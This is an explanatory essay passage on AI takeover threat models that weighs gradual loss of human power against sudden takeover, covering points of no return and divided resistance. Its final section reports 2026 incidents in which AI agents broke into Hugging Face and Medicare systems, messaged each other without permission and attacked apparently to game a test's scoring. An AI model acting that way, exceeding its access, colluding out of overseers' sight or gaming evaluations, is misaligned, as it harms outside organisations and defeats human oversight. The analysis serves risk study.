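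In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might not be able to reverse such a change. He imagined AI systems as 100 billion employees doing most of the world's work. People would have no other way to get that work done, and the employees together could stop anyone from dismissing them. Counting the AI systems, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back.

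The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, usually caused by a single extremely capable system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She thinks most writing about existential risk from AI has focused on decisive events and treated problems such as misinformation and surveillance as a separate, less serious subject.

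She illustrates accumulation with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals have broken into household devices, and AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Mass surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

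Kasirzadeh argues that a healthier society would have had a better chance of recovering from the attack in this story, which is so large that some readers might call it decisive. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast trouble can spread, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent, because most of the institutions it disrupted were working again within a few years.

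Her story also ends without a ruler. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues stress that people can lose control of what they care about even if no AI system gains it. A worldwide collapse would be an example, but it would not be total subjugation, which requires someone or something to do the subjugating. An accumulative collapse might make a later takeover easier, or it might destroy the power stations and factories that AI systems would need.

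Chin uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a smaller precedent. A large automated sale set off rapid selling by other programs, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in less than half an hour. Investors had grown dependent on such programs slowly, by handing trading over to them for years. The crash shows that a gradual change can end suddenly, but nobody lost power for long. Exchanges cancelled some of the strangest trades, and regulators soon introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices moved too fast.

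### Why people who share a threat stay divided

Slow change gives people time to unite, but they may not use it. Park and Tegmark built a mathematical model of a conflict between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and the companies and others who want to replace them. Each side may be split into several equal groups, which fight one at a time. A group's odds of winning a battle depend on its strength relative to its opponent's. After each battle the front line moves one step towards the loser, and a side wins the war when it drives the other all the way back.

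Suppose the companies act as one and are twice as strong as the whole resistance. In the model, the resistance's chance of winning the war falls quickly if it splits up.

| Groups in the resistance | Chance that a group wins a battle | Chance that the resistance wins the war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |
| 4 | 11% | 12.5% |

Two groups would do better by merging, but each has to make a sacrifice now, for example by joining a strike that doesn't yet concern it. Merging raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points, from roughly 24 to 33 per cent. If a group values victory at 100, merging is worth 9.5 to it, so it will accept a loss of 6 now. If it cares so little about the future that it values victory at only 50 today, merging is worth less than 5, so it will wait.

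Park and Tegmark call this kind of impatience myopia and describe four other reasons for waiting. Naive people underestimate how much defeat would hurt them. Collaborationists expect to gain from it. Defeatists believe the other side is so strong that unity would not help, while complacent people think their own side will win anyway. The last two groups hold opposite beliefs, but neither joins because both conclude that joining would make almost no difference.

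Digital artists are one example. In July 2022, AI programs made pictures that were promising but often poor, and many artists thought the threat was exaggerated. A year later, the programs were good enough to take away many artists' income. Hollywood's screenwriters acted sooner. They went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won protections against AI in their contracts. Actors, who were on strike at the same time, won protections soon afterwards.

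The advantage of unity in this model depends on the opponent being strong. Against a weak opponent, splitting into many groups can work better because the opponent then has to win more battles. Park and Tegmark assume a strong opponent throughout their analysis of why people wait. They also assume that any member can veto a merger, which makes unity harder to achieve than it often is. A union, for example, can strike without every worker's agreement. Park and Tegmark chose historical examples in which dividing an enemy worked, such as Napoleon's campaign, so the examples show only that it sometimes works.

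Still, the model explains why a slow threat can divide people more than a fast one. If AI replaced workers of every kind in the same month, they would have a reason to act together. If it replaces artists first, lawyers a few years later and managers after that, each group fights after the previous one has lost. Park and Tegmark also describe a race in which companies try to make people dependent on AI products before the public organises against them. A person who relies on an AI companion has a reason to vote against restricting it.

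### When it is already too late

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the moment to watch for with AI is the point of no return, the same point he made about the Spanish conquests. That moment could come years before AI systems control any government.

He gave three examples in which people would still be in charge. A company might have safely contained an extremely capable system, but nobody knows how to make it share human goals, and rivals who don't believe in the danger are about to release their own. Less capable systems might be earning so much money across the economy that no politician can slow them down. Or AI might be good at very little except persuasion, but have divided the public so badly that governments can no longer pay attention to the risk.

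The earlier example of a rising power shows how large the gap can be. If its strength doubles every six months, the rising power catches up with its rivals in month 20. The rivals need 12 months to respond, so they have to start by about month 8, when the rising power is only a quarter as strong. If its strength doubles every four months, they have to start between the first and second month, when it is an eighth as strong. If they miss the deadline they lose, even though they would win easily if they could fight that day.

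This makes the contrast between sudden and gradual takeover less sharp. An AI system might carry out a coup in one night, using computers that people may have spent ten years giving it access to. A slow loss of power might become irreversible through one ordinary-looking decision, such as closing the last school that trained people to run a power grid. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might disappear over several years without a single turning point, and that this may already have begun.

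Kokotajlo warned in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a takeover might happen before economic growth speeds up. Anyone who waited for the growth figures before worrying would then be too late. The figures are also delayed, because statisticians publish a first estimate weeks after each quarter ends and often revise it later.

His definition is a little loose, however. Sometimes the point of no return is the day when nobody can change the outcome, and sometimes it is the day when "we" have significantly less influence than before. Those could be decades apart. By "we" he meant people working to reduce the risks of AI. Even if this small group failed, a government or a frightened public could still act. If people believe too early that the moment has passed, they will give up, like the defeatists in Park and Tegmark's model.

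### Whether slow change is easier to correct

Slow change gives people time to learn from mistakes. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans might be destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out. Thirteen years was soon enough because the damage built up slowly, but it would have been far too long to respond to a military coup.

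Climate change is slow and visible too, and Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to it. Governments have known about it for decades, yet global emissions are still far above their level when governments first promised to act. Climate change differs from ozone damage mainly in how hard it is to stop. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes, but almost everyone relied on coal, oil or gas. AI is likewise easier to stop while few people depend on it than once most businesses do.

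Suppose a government hands a tenth of its officials' work to AI each year, and can train enough people to take back a twentieth each year. If it changes its mind after one year, reversal takes two years. After eight years, reversal takes sixteen, and some of the people who could have done the training will have retired. Slow change therefore gives people many chances to stop, but the longer they wait, the longer and harder the reversal will be.

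Each step in a gradual loss of power may also be too small to fight over. Christiano noted that if companies' safety work is good at fixing minor failures, there may never be a medium-sized failure that frightens people into acting before one that nobody can fix. A failed takeover attempt might alarm people much more than ten years of gradual change.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegating work to AI from losing power permanently. People can still recover if they keep the right to decide, have other ways to get the work done, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The ability to recover is therefore a better test of whether people have lost power than the speed of the change. For example, a hospital could turn off its AI systems for one day every few months to see whether staff can still treat patients. If they can't, the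 hospital has lost its alternative, however long that took.

Gradual change is probably safer than sudden change, because a society can sometimes respond within several years but rarely within several days. But this advantage depends on people checking which changes they can still reverse, and it is greatest early on. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, much as governments limit nuclear weapons, along with separate bodies that watch for smaller harms in each part of society and share what they find. A regulator who looked only for a sudden takeover might miss the slow loss of the people and skills needed to stop one.

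### How long it took to notice in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, give some idea of how long detection takes in practice. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report in August. By then, Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least four days.

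METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many agents had therefore worked together for a short time without their owner noticing, as Holden Karnofsky had assumed they could, though more than a third of them took no part in the attack.

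OpenAI's agents also reached US government sites that summer. In June they gained access to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and nobody discovered this until August, between one and three months later. If a hostile system doubled in strength every month, it would be eight times stronger after three months.

Neither incident was a takeover. METR concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test scored answers, which is a narrow aim, and the agents gained no lasting authority over anyone. People could also still stop these systems. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and in September, after another incident, it said it would pause more.

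The Hugging Face attack is evidence that AI systems can do serious harm while pursuing ordinary tasks, and that their owners may be slow to find out. It isn't an example of Bostrom's treacherous turn. An agent that was waiting until it could win would have had good reason not to give itself away by attacking a well-known company over a test score.

These incidents can't show how quickly people generally notice intrusions, because the delay can be measured only after someone discovers the intrusion. If agents entered ten other systems in June and nobody has found out, no report would include them, and the average delay would look much shorter than it really is.
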